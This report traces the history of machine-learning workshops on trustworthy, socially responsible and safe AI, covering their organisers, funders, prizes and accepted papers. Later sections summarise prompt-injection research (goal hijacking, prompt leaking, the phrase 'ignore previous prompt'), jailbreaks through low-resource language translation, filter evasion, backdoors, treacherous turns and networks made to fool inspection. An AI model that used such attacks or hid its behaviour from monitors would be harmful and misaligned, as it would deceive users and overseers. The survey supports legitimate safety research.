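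The call for papers covered attacks, defences, the theory of adversarial learning, safety in real-world deployment, formal verification, explainable AI and "futuristic concerns about AI safety". The last topic is a rare reference to long-term safety in these workshops, though the organisers did not specify the concerns.

Chen and colleagues list 50 accepted papers. Only two have the word "safe" in the title, and both are about reinforcement learning. None of the titles clearly refers to risks from more advanced systems. The closest is "Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents", by Hendrycks and others, including two of the workshop's organisers. Security researchers submitted most of the papers, on subjects such as backdoors (hidden triggers that make an otherwise normal model misbehave).

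Open Philanthropy, which had also sponsored the 2020 workshop, gave the workshop $3,000 and classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The money paid for a best paper award of $1,000, an honourable mention of $500 and free conference registrations. ICLR (2021) lists 25 recipients of the registrations. A funder concerned with long-term safety was thus supporting research on near-term safety. It may have had reasons similar to those for connecting the two communities, but the papers show little sign that the grant changed what people worked on.

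The best paper, by Tian Li and colleagues, shows how two of these topics, robustness and fairness, can be addressed together. In federated learning, many devices train a model together without pooling their data. A faulty or malicious device can spoil the shared model, and one that suits most devices may work badly on unusual ones. Li and colleagues give each device a personalised model to make the system both more robust and fairer. Fairness here means similar performance across devices, whereas the organisers of later workshops wrote about discrimination by race or gender.

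The same conference also hosted a workshop on "responsible AI". Its organisers called for work on fairness, explainability, safety and robustness, and on when these aims conflict. These subjects were close to those of the workshops on trustworthy machine learning.

### Socially responsible machine learning

Four of the seven organisers of the security and safety workshop joined the ten-person team that organised Socially Responsible Machine Learning, an online workshop at ICML on 24 July 2021. The new members included Chaowei Xiao and Anima Anandkumar. ICML's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (2021) lists a junior committee and a senior committee of five established researchers.

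Xiao, Anandkumar and colleagues wanted systems that are "fair, robust, private, transparent, and interpretable". In *Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, they argue that most researchers study these properties separately and know little about how they are connected. They also repeat the complaint from 2020 about problems that are mathematically convenient but hard to apply. They accepted 25 papers, including one on the carbon emissions of private machine learning and one on whether people trust advice more if they think it comes from AI.

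The workshop moved to ICLR on 29 April 2022, with six of the same organisers in a team of twelve. It accepted 28 papers. The team now asked directly for work on combinations of properties and the trade-offs between them (ICLR, 2022). Several of the abstracts that Xiao, Zhang and colleagues published in *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* address these topics.

Yiqiao Liao and Parinaz Naghizadeh studied whether fairness rules still work when the data is biased. For example, earlier decision makers may have wrongly recorded some qualified people from a disadvantaged group as unqualified. Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of each group, regardless of who is qualified, so these errors do not affect whether a system satisfies it. Equalised odds requires error rates to be equal across groups, both for qualified people and for unqualified people, so a system can satisfy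 it on the biased records but violate it in reality. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on how much a developer trusts the records.

Irem Ergun and colleagues found a conflict between privacy and fairness in secure aggregation, in which a server learns only the sum of many users' contributions. The method requires a lot of communication, so people with poor wireless connections take part less and the resulting model may serve them worse. Ergun and colleagues reduced the communication by a factor of up to 27.

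Randomised smoothing makes a model more robust by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove that small changes to the input will not alter the result, but it also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Miklós Horváth and colleagues built a system that selects, for each image, either a smoothed model or a more accurate one without guarantees. In one test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it classified 80.0% of unaltered images correctly and could guarantee a correct answer for 28.2% under any permitted change.

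These papers are better evidence for grouping robustness, security and privacy together than the argument from stability is. They describe cases in which improving one property damages another, or a method for one fails because of a problem with another.

### New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning

Sijia Liu, Pin-Yu Chen, Dongxiao Zhu, Eric Wong, Kathrin Grosse, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Sanmi Koyejo ran the first New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning workshop at ICML in Baltimore on 22 July 2022. Lakkaraju had also organised the debugging workshop three years earlier. The organisers accepted 53 papers, including seven in a "blue sky" track for idea papers of at most two pages (ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022)).

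Besides attacks, defences and theory, the organisers wanted work that used adversarial methods to explain models, reduce bias or protect privacy. They called some of this "adversarial ML for good", continuing the 2020 organisers' idea of friendly uses. The best paper award went to work on how well a model transfers when people, who need not be attackers, change their behaviour in response to its decisions, as loan applicants do when they learn what a bank looks for.

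### How the NeurIPS 2022 workshop differed

The workshop on Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML) took place online at NeurIPS on 9 December 2022. Five of its six organisers, Huan Zhang, Chaowei Xiao, Zico Kolter, Anima Anandkumar and Bo Li, had been on the ICLR workshop team that April. The sixth, Linyi Li, was new to the team.

In a passage headed "Points of difference", TSRML's organisers accept that its subjects overlap with those of workshops on adversarial robustness, which also cover attacks on models. They argue that those workshops have no central theme of social responsibility and do not aim to address societal issues directly. The organisers had a practical reason to make this comparison, since NeurIPS asks for one in workshop proposals.

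That distinction is too sharp to describe other organisers' calls for papers, because the New Frontiers organisers had listed fairness, bias, privacy and health care among their subjects five months earlier. Papers are a better test than calls, so the table counts titles containing "fair" or "fairness" and those containing a form of "adversarial", "adversary" or "attack". A title can count in both columns.

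| Workshop | Accepted papers | Fairness in title | Adversaries or attacks in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards Trustworthy ML, ICLR 2020 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Security and Safety, ICLR 2021 | 50 | 1 | 26 |
| Socially Responsible ML, ICML 2021 | 25 | 8 | 3 |
| Socially Responsible ML, ICLR 2022 | 28 | 6 | 2 |
| New Frontiers in Adversarial ML, ICML 2022 | 53 | 2 | 33 |

A search for words in titles misses some relevant papers, such as one on "debiasing" neural networks, but the gap is too large to be explained by wording alone. The two socially responsible workshops attracted a different mix of papers from the other three, even though they shared several organisers with the security and safety workshop. Changing the title and call for papers seems to have brought in different authors, or at least different work.

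The evidence for TSRML itself is weaker. Three of the six contributed talks in NeurIPS's *Schedule* (2022) were about adversarial robustness: one on graphs, one on systems with several agents and one on using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as a defence. The others covered private fine-tuning, conversational explanations, and checks on contributions to federated learning. None was about fairness, but two of the six contributed talks at ICLR that April were. Six talks are a small sample, and the posters may have been more varied. However, the organisers chose these papers to be presented to everyone, and most would have suited a workshop on adversarial robustness or privacy.

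### Series and shared words

In *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML), Zhang, Li and colleagues call their workshop the "first attempt" to bridge the gap between security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. Only game theory was new, because the same group had brought the other communities together in April. The organisers of the 2021 security and safety workshop had also used almost the same phrase about their own two communities. Elsewhere, the TSRML organisers more accurately refer to "this workshop series".

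The four workshops from ICLR 2021 to NeurIPS 2022 are best understood as one series under three names. Bo Li organised all four, and each team shared at least four members with the one before. The aim to "chart out important directions for future work and cross-community collaborations" appeared in the ICML 2019 security call, before the series began, and again in the calls of May 2021 and December 2022. A new title was an advantage at conferences whose workshop chairs look for new subjects, but the organisers may simply have become more interested in social questions.

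None of the five organisers of Towards Trustworthy ML ran any of those four workshops, although Kolter spoke at Towards Trustworthy ML and Papernot spoke at the ICML workshop in 2021. The two events share a research community and much of their subject matter.

Other workshops used the word "trustworthy" for different topics. Progress and Challenges in Building Trustworthy Embodied AI took place at the same NeurIPS as TSRML. NeurIPS lists its organisers as Chen Tang, Karen Leung, Leilani Gilpin, Jiachen Li and Changliu Liu, none of whom organised TSRML. They invited work on robots and other physical agents, including people's trust in the robots they work with, but did not list fairness or privacy (the embodied AI call).

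The organisers of a 2023 workshop on backdoors treated the trustworthy workshops as part of the history of security. Their list, ICLR's *Related Workshops*, runs from a 2017 NeurIPS workshop on computer security through ICML 2019, Towards Trustworthy ML and the security and safety workshop to TSRML. It includes several computer vision workshops but omits Safe Machine Learning and the uncertainty series.

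### One problem in five settings

Out-of-distribution detection appears throughout these workshops, though organisers gave different reasons for studying it. The uncertainty workshop treated it as a technical problem of model confidence. ICML (2019) gives the example of a network trained to read handwritten digits that confidently classifies a picture of a cat as a digit.

This happens because such networks usually compute a score z for each of the ten digits and convert the scores into probabilities with the formula pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). The ten probabilities always add up to 1, so the network has no output for "none of these". If the image of the cat happens to produce a score for one digit that is 5 points above all the others, that digit gets a probability of 94%. A detector separately measures how familiar the input is and rejects anything below a threshold.

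The organisers of Towards Trustworthy ML came to a related idea from security. They suggested models that answer "don't know" because nobody had built a classifier that gives the right answer under every attack. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues supported this idea theoretically in a talk at ICLR 2022. They considered an attacker who can move an input any distance within the network's internal representation, but only in random directions. They proved that such an attacker can defeat any classifier that must always answer, but a classifier that may abstain can withstand the attack if the classes are far enough apart and the representation has enough dimensions.

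Socially Responsible Machine Learning presented the problem as a harm to society. In 2022 its website listed unreliable behaviour under "domain shift", when a model is given data from a different source, alongside discrimination and leaks of medical records. One invited talk was about detecting unfamiliar inputs while a system is running. The TSRML organisers also mentioned domain shift as one reason opaque models produce outcomes that nobody can predict or explain.

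The New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning workshop included work on attacks against detectors. An attacker can alter a picture of a cat until a detector accepts it as a digit. Alexander Meinke, Julian Bitterwolf and Matthias Hein presented a paper on detection that provably withstands such attacks. Another team tried to use gradients to detect both adversarial and unfamiliar inputs.

An author with a new detector could therefore have submitted it to any of these workshops with a different introduction. The method might need no changes for the uncertainty and social responsibility workshops, but for the adversarial workshop it would also have to withstand attempts to fool it.

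### Large models from 2022

The ICLR 2022 organisers were the first in this line of workshops to justify their workshop by pointing to foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then use for many tasks. They named BERT and GPT-3 as examples and listed misuse and economic effects among the concerns. Most of the papers they accepted were still about classifiers, federated learning and tabular data.

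Two papers at the other 2022 workshops dealt more directly with the new problem. At New Frontiers, Eric Mitchell and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", meant to make a foundation model harder to adapt for harmful purposes. Earlier work on trust had mostly examined whether a system behaves well in its intended use, whereas this paper addressed the danger from users who adapt it for another. At TSRML, another team presented a way to fine-tune foundation models privately by adjusting only their bias terms, a small fraction of the numbers that training normally changes.

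Large models first appeared in the workshop titles in May 2023. Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues report in *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* that ICLR accepted 26 of 51 workshop proposals that year. The chairs tried to avoid workshops on very similar subjects, yet three of the titles contain "trustworthy". One was Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models, another concerned health care, and the third concerned the pitfalls of limited data and computation. By then the word was too broad to distinguish one workshop from another, so organisers had to add the kind of model or the setting, as they also did in later titles such as Responsible Foundation Models in 2025 and Trustworthy AI for Good in 2026.

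## Machine learning safety: the NeurIPS 2022 workshop and its prizes

NeurIPS held two online workshops on closely related subjects on 9 December 2022, TSRML and the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. The Machine Learning Safety organisers wanted much of the same research on robustness, but they also offered $50,000 to authors who explained how their papers related to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Earlier workshops at the three conferences had accepted papers on long-term safety, but apparently none had paid authors to write about existential risk.

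### The four parts of ML safety

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had divided the problems of machine learning (ML) safety into four groups: withstanding hazards, identifying hazards, steering systems and reducing hazards in deployment. Three of the paper's four authors helped organise the workshop, which used the same division. On the conference website, NeurIPS gives these definitions:

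- Robustness means designing systems that stay reliable when they face adversaries or highly unusual situations.
- Monitoring means detecting anomalies and malicious use, and discovering things a model can do that its developers did not intend, such as misbehaving when it meets a hidden trigger.
- Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even though the values are hard to specify. For example, an agent should accept correction and should not adopt harmful subgoals on the way to its goal.
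- Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider risks from the way people handle ML systems, for example to defend against cyberattacks, help groups cooperate or improve the decisions of public servants.

The 2021 paper first called this last area "external safety", and Hendrycks and colleagues renamed it "systemic safety" in a later version. Unlike the rest of the definition, it covers building a system to protect something else, such as a computer network, rather than making the system itself safer.

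The organisers of Safe Machine Learning at ICLR in 2019 had used three categories: specification, robustness and assurance. Alignment covers much of what they called specification, and monitoring resembles assurance, but they had no category like systemic safety. They listed fairness and privacy by name, but neither word appears in the 2022 description. TSRML's organisers asked for papers on both subjects, so their workshop was a more obvious place to send them.

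### The organisers and their funder

The organisers were Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Song and Steinhardt worked at Berkeley, Krakovna at DeepMind and Carlini at Google. Hendrycks writes in *ML Safety* that he had recently completed a doctorate at Berkeley, advised by Song and Steinhardt, and had become director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit.

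All five had organised earlier workshops on related subjects. Steinhardt had worked on the reliability and alignment workshops of 2016 and 2017, Krakovna on Safe Machine Learning, Hendrycks on the uncertainty series, Carlini on Towards Trustworthy ML and Song on the 2021 workshop for security and safety researchers. They came from several groups that had mostly run separate events.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) paid for the workshop. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives a budget of $110,000, of which $100,000 was for awards. About $520 was for the event itself, and most of the rest covered staff time. By comparison, the security and safety workshop at ICLR in 2021 awarded $1,500 in prizes.

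### Hendrycks's reasons for addressing the whole field

Hendrycks had explained the reasons for the broad definition in 2021, in a comment on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter. The paper describes so many unsolved problems that Hendrycks thought they would need thousands of researchers. The main discussions of safety therefore had to move beyond the small community of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety, and researchers to take it at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants.

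Hendrycks did not expect philosophical arguments about alignment to attract many people, but thought interesting problems and prestige might. He also thought researchers who had learned to prevent existing risks would be easier to persuade to work on unfamiliar ones. A larger field could make safety methods cheaper, so that developers would be more willing to adopt them, and could produce the many small improvements that a few specialists in existential risk could not make alone. For this to work, alignment researchers had to stop excluding people who worked on near-term problems or had no connection with effective altruism.

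This strategy influenced the choice of problems and the wording of the paper. Most machine learning researchers work on areas like text and images and do not use reinforcement learning, so Hendrycks and colleagues included problems that could be studied without it. They also avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most tasks) because Hendrycks thought it would put off most academics. For the same reason, they hinted at existential risk or called it "permanent catastrophe".

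The weakness of this approach is that researchers can relabel their existing work. Someone who works on adversarial examples could submit the same paper to an ML safety workshop without contributing anything more to long-term safety. Hendrycks considers such work useful in the long term because an agent that optimises an imperfect proxy for human values will tend to exploit the proxy's errors. Goodfellow gave much the same reason in 2017.

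CAIS's figures suggest that the relabelling problem matters. In its 2023 evaluation, CAIS treated an hour of research on Trojans (hidden triggers in a model) as worth ten hours on adversarial robustness, and an hour on power aversion, which aims to keep AI systems from seeking power, as worth a hundred. CAIS describes its assumptions as first-pass guesses, and the exact ratios mean little. But adversarial robustness was the subject that many researchers could most easily bring to the workshop, and CAIS, which funded the workshop, valued it far less than the alternatives.

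### The terms of the prizes

The organisers offered $50,000 of the $100,000 for the best papers and the other $50,000 to authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. These explanations had to engage with existing arguments for existential risks or with strategies to reduce them. The ML Safety Newsletter described the second prize a little more broadly, as being for papers that discussed reducing "catastrophic or existential risks". It gave 30 September as the deadline for all submissions.

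A year earlier, Hendrycks had thought it wiser to leave existential risk implicit. The prize let the organisers reward people who discussed the subject while keeping the call acceptable to those who did not want to. An author could submit an ordinary paper on robustness and ignore the second $50,000.

Authors who wanted an example to follow could use *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which Hendrycks co-wrote and published in June 2022. It includes an X-Risk Sheet, a form researchers can use to analyse their own safety papers. It also explains how naive attempts to improve safety can backfire, and recommends improving the balance between safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, so a good analysis has to consider both effects.

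In a comment in the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks gave several examples of how to connect a technical problem with existential risk. Anomaly detection might help identify engineered microorganisms or deceptive AI systems. Work on backdoors might help researchers detect a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to behave badly. Better cyberdefence might prevent the spread of powerful models, which Hendrycks thought could be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons.

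These connections are plausible, but some depend on several untested steps. For example, a detector that recognises unusual photographs may not catch a system that is trying to look normal. The organisers presumably required entrants to take the existing arguments seriously so that they would address such gaps.

It is unclear how well the entrants did this. The Center for AI Safety confirms that it paid awards for analyses of existential risk that authors added as appendices, but it doesn't name the winners or describe their analyses. That information isn't readily available elsewhere, and neither is the number of authors who tried for the prize.

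The workshop was one of several competitions offering large prizes at the time. The ML Safety Newsletter also advertised $50,000 for detecting Trojans, $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse, and $625,000 for forecasting world events with machine learning. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about the future of AI. The exchange went bankrupt in November, a month before the workshop.

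### The best papers

*Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an essay by the software company AE Studio, reports that ten papers received best-paper awards. If the organisers divided the prize money equally, each award was worth $5,000. AE Studio's researchers won in the adversarial robustness category, and the company lists MIT, Oxford, DeepMind, Berkeley and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell among the other winners.

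*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), the company's winning paper, showed that people with little technical skill could manipulate GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Developers often build a product by writing instructions for such a model and adding whatever the user types, so a user can type a new instruction, such as one to ignore everything before it. Perez and Ribeiro studied goal hijacking, in which the model drops its original task for the attacker's, and prompt leaking, in which it reveals the developer's instructions. They built PromptInject, a framework for systematically generating and testing such attacks.

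This was adversarial research in which the input was a plain sentence instead of a slightly altered image. It was timely because OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the workshop, and users were already sharing ways around its safety training.

Another award went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate of Oxford. Their paper is about side effects, a subject that appeared in none of the paper titles at Safe Machine Learning in 2019. According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, they used measures of an agent's impact to prevent side effects while letting it finish its task. An agent penalised for every change may do nothing, so a useful penalty has to distinguish the changes the task requires from the rest.

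### What else came in

The workshop accepted over one hundred papers, according to AE Studio. New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning had accepted about half as many in July, and Safe Machine Learning about a third as many in 2019. The organisers do not seem to have published the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The prize money probably helped attract papers, but the broad definition and the growing interest in large language models may have helped too.

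*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter written on the day of the workshop, summarises 15 of the papers. At least five deal with attacks on models or ways around their filters. One team found that the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion blocked only 17 concepts and was easy to circumvent. Two more are about recognising inputs outside a model's training data or competence, a subject the uncertainty workshops also covered.

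About a third of the 15 papers concern alignment. In one, Skalse and Abate disputed the common assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximising an expected reward. One of their counterexamples is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, which concerns what could still happen, rather than what does happen, as a reward normally would. Another team tested debate, a proposed method of supervising advanced systems in which a person judges arguments for opposing answers. They found that it did not help people answer questions better.

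One interpretability paper traced how a language model predicts which of two people a sentence will name next, and identified the components that copy the right name into the output. Another showed that a network can be altered to defeat feature visualisation, a technique for showing what different parts of a network respond to. If developers can make a network look harmless under inspection, monitoring methods must also withstand deliberate tampering.

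The newsletter's writers follow alignment research, so their selection may overrepresent it. Even so, alignment makes up a larger share of their selection than it did of the papers at Safe Machine Learning in 2019, where Krakovna classed five of the 35 accepted papers as long-term safety or value alignment.

Other accepted work had little to do with attacks or alignment. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) examined the prescription drug monitoring programmes that many US states run, several of which use a risk score produced by machine learning. The paper applied an established safety engineering method to the whole system, including the people who use the score, to find social and ethical risks and ways to control them through design. It would also have suited TSRML.

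### The day itself

NeurIPS 2022 was partly in person and partly online. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) report that they accepted 63 of 106 proposals and assigned 48 to the conference venue on 2 and 3 December and 15 to an online day on 9 December. They had asked applicants which format they preferred, and a substantial number chose online, but it is not clear whether the ML safety team did. In *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022) announced a separate gathering where people at the venue could meet others interested in ML safety.

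The online workshop lasted no more than seven hours, with poster sessions in the morning and afternoon and a live panel of invited speakers. Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh took part in the recorded *Panel Discussion* (2022). Sharon Li had founded the uncertainty series with Hendrycks and others. Bo Li helped organise TSRML, which ran the same day, so anyone interested in both workshops had to move between them or watch recordings. Online workshops on trustworthy robotics and on monitoring deployed systems also took place that day.

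CAIS did not publish a direct attendance figure with its evaluation, but it estimated the cost per participant at about $200, which implies about 550 participants on a budget of $110,000. This includes people who submitted papers and people who watched at least one complete presentation. CAIS calls these estimates very rough. A large share of the participants were probably authors, since the workshop accepted over a hundred papers, many with several authors.

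### Was it the first to discuss existential risk?

The organisers wrote in their announcement that they knew of no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference that emphasised and explicitly discussed existential risks. They were well placed to know, since Steinhardt and Krakovna had organised the earlier workshops most likely to fit that description.

The descriptions of those earlier workshops support them. In 2016, NIPS described Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild as covering systems that operate at a scale people can no longer easily monitor, but the examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants. The organisers of the 2017 alignment workshop presented alignment as a problem of incentives. In 2019, ICLR warned that more advanced systems might find cleverer ways to exploit a badly specified objective. None of these descriptions mentions human extinction or existential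 risk. Speakers and authors may well have discussed these risks on the day, but the organisers did not emphasise them.

The claim also depends on what counts as a top machine learning conference. SafeAI, the workshop series at the AAAI conference, had held another edition in February and March 2022. SafeAI's *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022) lists among its organisers Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. AAAI covers AI in general, so the series does not contradict the claim as worded, but a reader could easily read too much into it.

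The description on the NeurIPS website does not mention existential risk either. It refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks", which is hardly more explicit than ICLR's wording in 2019. Someone who found the workshop through the conference programme might not have known that existential risk was one of its themes. The main evidence for the organisers' claim is therefore the prize and their announcement of it.

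### After the workshop

The workshop does not appear to have been held again. In its July 2023 evaluation, CAIS considered a hypothetical version with $75,000 less in prizes, which it estimated would have had about 70% of the benefit. This suggests that a repeat would not have needed another $100,000 in prize money.

Hendrycks (2023) presented *Surveying Safety Research Directions* at a FAR.AI workshop in February 2023. The talk began with automation and unequal power, then covered AI systems that manipulate the public, AI weapons and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Hendrycks said that some of these dangers could become existential in combination, a point that the 2021 paper had deliberately left implicit.

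## Socially responsible language modelling: the SoLaR workshops

The Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop at NeurIPS 2023 invited papers on both discrimination and systems that pursue the wrong goal, as long as they were about language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate text. At NeurIPS the year before, a paper on discrimination would have fit best at TSRML, and one on systems that pursue the wrong goal at the ML safety workshop.

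The organisers wanted to promote "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety" in language model research, according to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023). They argued that researchers should address risks from the earliest stages of development, and also encouraged philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers to submit work.

### Safety and FATE

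The organisers stated their main aim most directly in the description of the second edition, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (NeurIPS 2024). They hoped to promote collaboration between AI safety researchers and the FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) community. They also wanted technical and policy researchers to work together.

They did not explain what had kept safety and FATE researchers apart, but some reasons are fairly clear. FATE researchers mostly start from harm that people already suffer, such as when a hiring program rejects women, and ask who is responsible for it. Many safety researchers start from systems that nobody has built yet. So some FATE researchers see talk of human extinction as a distraction from what AI companies are already doing, while some safety researchers see present harms as small by comparison. FATE researchers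 also have their own conferences, including FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society).

Hendrycks had also seen the separation from the safety side, and in 2021 he urged alignment researchers to stop excluding people who worked on near-term problems. The separation was still being discussed in October 2025, when Nicholas Carlini, by then at Anthropic, gave a keynote at the conference that hosted the third SoLaR. According to *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), from CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, Carlini described the different "camps" of safety research and covered harms ranging from sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, to existential risk.

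### The three editions

| Edition | Date | Invited talks | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, New Orleans | 16 December 2023 | 6 | 60 |
| NeurIPS, Vancouver | 14 December 2024 | 5 | 71 |
| COLM, Montreal | 10 October 2025 | 3 | 25 |

The organisers do not seem to have published attendance or submission numbers for any edition.

NeurIPS lists twelve organisers for the first SoLaR workshop. Six of them also organised the second: Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Robert Kirk, David Krueger and Usman Anwar. The other six were Su Lin Blodgett, Samuel Bowman, Kawin Ethayarajh, Jakob Foerster, Roberta Raileanu and Laura Ruis. The first team included people from both alignment and bias research. Krueger had helped organise the 2017 alignment workshop, and Blodgett was known for research on bias in language technology.

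In the invited talks, Deborah Raji spoke about evaluating real-world harms and Diyi Yang about culture and socially aware language processing. Andy Zou spoke about universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass the safety training of many different models, and Owain Evans about whether models can reason without writing out their steps. The economist Anton Korinek discussed both economic disruption and alignment, and Yejin Choi discussed both privacy and how a model can serve people with different values.

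Choi joined the organisers for 2024, along with Maarten Sap, Abulhair Saparov, Kayo Yin, Liwei Jiang and Valentina Pyatkin. Zico Kolter, who had helped organise TSRML, spoke about the robustness of language models. Been Kim spoke about interpretability, Rida Qadri about designing AI for a culturally rich world, and Peter Henderson about aligning machine learning with law. Hannah Rose Kirk described two randomised trials, carried out inside the UK government, on AI's effects on society. SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* gives the programme.

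That year's panel addressed the disagreement directly, with the organisers asking whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable, more general language models at all. Foerster moderated, and the panellists were Yoshua Bengio, Jeff Clune and Margaret Mitchell. Bengio has warned of existential risk, and Mitchell is a leading researcher on AI ethics. The question was a good choice because a person can oppose the race for more capable models for either community's reasons.

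The website of the third edition, SoLaR (2025), lists Yulia Tsvetkov, David Duvenaud and Golnoosh Farnadi as invited speakers. Tsvetkov spoke about the safety and ethics of language model agents in health care. Duvenaud, an organiser of the 2016 and 2017 workshops on reliability and alignment, argued that alignment is not enough, because institutions and states may seek power once very advanced AI exists.

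### The move to COLM

COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, first met in 2024. Amazon Science (2025) describes its goal as building a community of researchers from different disciplines who want to understand, improve and critique language models. It is much smaller than NeurIPS, and CNTR put its 2025 attendance at over a thousand.

The organisers do not appear to have given a reason for the move. The most obvious one is that everyone at COLM works on SoLaR's subject. A rejection by NeurIPS is less likely. SoLaR opened for submissions on 5 June 2025, and NeurIPS did not announce its 2026 workshops until July of that year. If NeurIPS kept a similar timetable in 2025, the organisers had settled on COLM before NeurIPS chose its workshops.

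The number of accepted papers fell by almost two thirds. A smaller conference would account for much of the drop, and authors had only about three weeks from when submissions opened to the extended deadline.

There is no confirmed fourth edition. SoLaR is missing from both the ICML 2026 workshop list that Neu and Paquette announced and the list of workshops that NeurIPS will host this month. COLM (2026) scheduled workshops for 9 October, but it is unclear whether SoLaR was one of them. A return to NeurIPS would now require a smaller team, since the conference limited each workshop to eight organisers in 2026.

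### What the calls asked for

In SoLaR's 2024 call for papers, the organisers listed nine subjects for technical work:

- security and privacy
- bias and exclusion
- how developers build and release models, including their use of crowdworkers
- safety, robustness and alignment
- auditing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and evaluation
- risks from new kinds of input and output, such as images
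- transparency, explainability and interpretability
- uses for social good, including models for languages with little training text
- lessons from other fields

A second track, for sociotechnical work, covered economic effects, risk assessment, regulation and the philosophy of alignment and safety. The organisers suggested that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES would also suit this track. They gave it separate reviewers, so a legal scholar's argument would not go to someone who expected experiments. The tracks separated technical work from policy work, not safety from FATE, so a test for gender bias and a new jailbreak would both go to the technical track's reviewers.

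The submission terms also helped people from outside machine learning. The organisers did not accept scientific papers already published in an archival venue, but they did accept policy or philosophy papers published outside the main machine learning venues. Authors could submit up to five pages and could also send the same work to NeurIPS or ICLR. The organisers encouraged but did not require a statement on the work's ethical aspects and consequences for society.

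The 2025 call changed little from 2024. The subjects, tracks, page limit and reading list stayed the same, and the general description of the workshop is almost word for word that of 2023. The organisers replaced NeurIPS with COLM in the rules on concurrent submission and stated explicitly that papers would be non-archival. On the workshop's main page, they also mentioned research with human participants as an example of sociotechnical work.

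The reading list is a modest attempt to bridge FATE and alignment research. It includes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential FATE paper on the harms of large language models, and work on stereotypes and on the treatment of data workers in Latin America. It also includes papers on reward hacking and the alignment of language agents.

### How many papers crossed the divide

NeurIPS published the abstracts of all 60 papers from the first edition, and the table below uses them to show how far the two subjects overlapped. It sorts the papers by the main subjects of their abstracts, ignoring passing mentions. "Safety" covers attacks, misuse, robustness, alignment, deception and the oversight of powerful models. "FATE" covers bias and stereotypes, unequal service to different groups, the question of whose values or languages a model reflects, accountability and ethical standards.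 A paper counts under "both" if it deals substantially with something from each list.

| Category | Papers, 2023 | Of which spotlights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 23 | 7 |
| FATE | 14 | 3 |
| Both | 8 | 1 |
| Neither | 15 | 5 |

Spotlights are papers that the organisers singled out. The last row includes three papers on privacy and five on interpretability in general. Counting the privacy papers as FATE and the interpretability papers as safety would give 28 safety papers and 17 FATE papers, but still only eight on both. Some papers are hard to classify. For example, one team found that a method for making models forget part of their training data can also make them less fair. Treating all such "unlearning" as safety research would raise the number of papers on both to nine.

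Both communities therefore submitted a reasonable number of papers, though the safety community submitted more. Part of that lead came from the organisers, since Chan co-wrote three of the 23 safety papers, one of them with Krueger.

Of the eight papers on both subjects, two broadly survey what makes a model trustworthy or well-behaved, two propose outside oversight of developers, and one analyses the vagueness of the word "alignment". The other three develop or test a technical method, and they make the best case for the workshop's aim.

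Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach won the best paper award for one of these. They translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text and sent them to GPT-4. The model gave usable help with 79% of the requests, about as often as with the best jailbreaks then known. Translating into more widely used languages worked much less well. Developers had done little safety training in the languages with little training text. This inequality, of a kind FATE researchers study, had mainly disadvantaged the people who speak those languages, but it now created a security risk for everyone because anyone with a free translation tool could exploit it.

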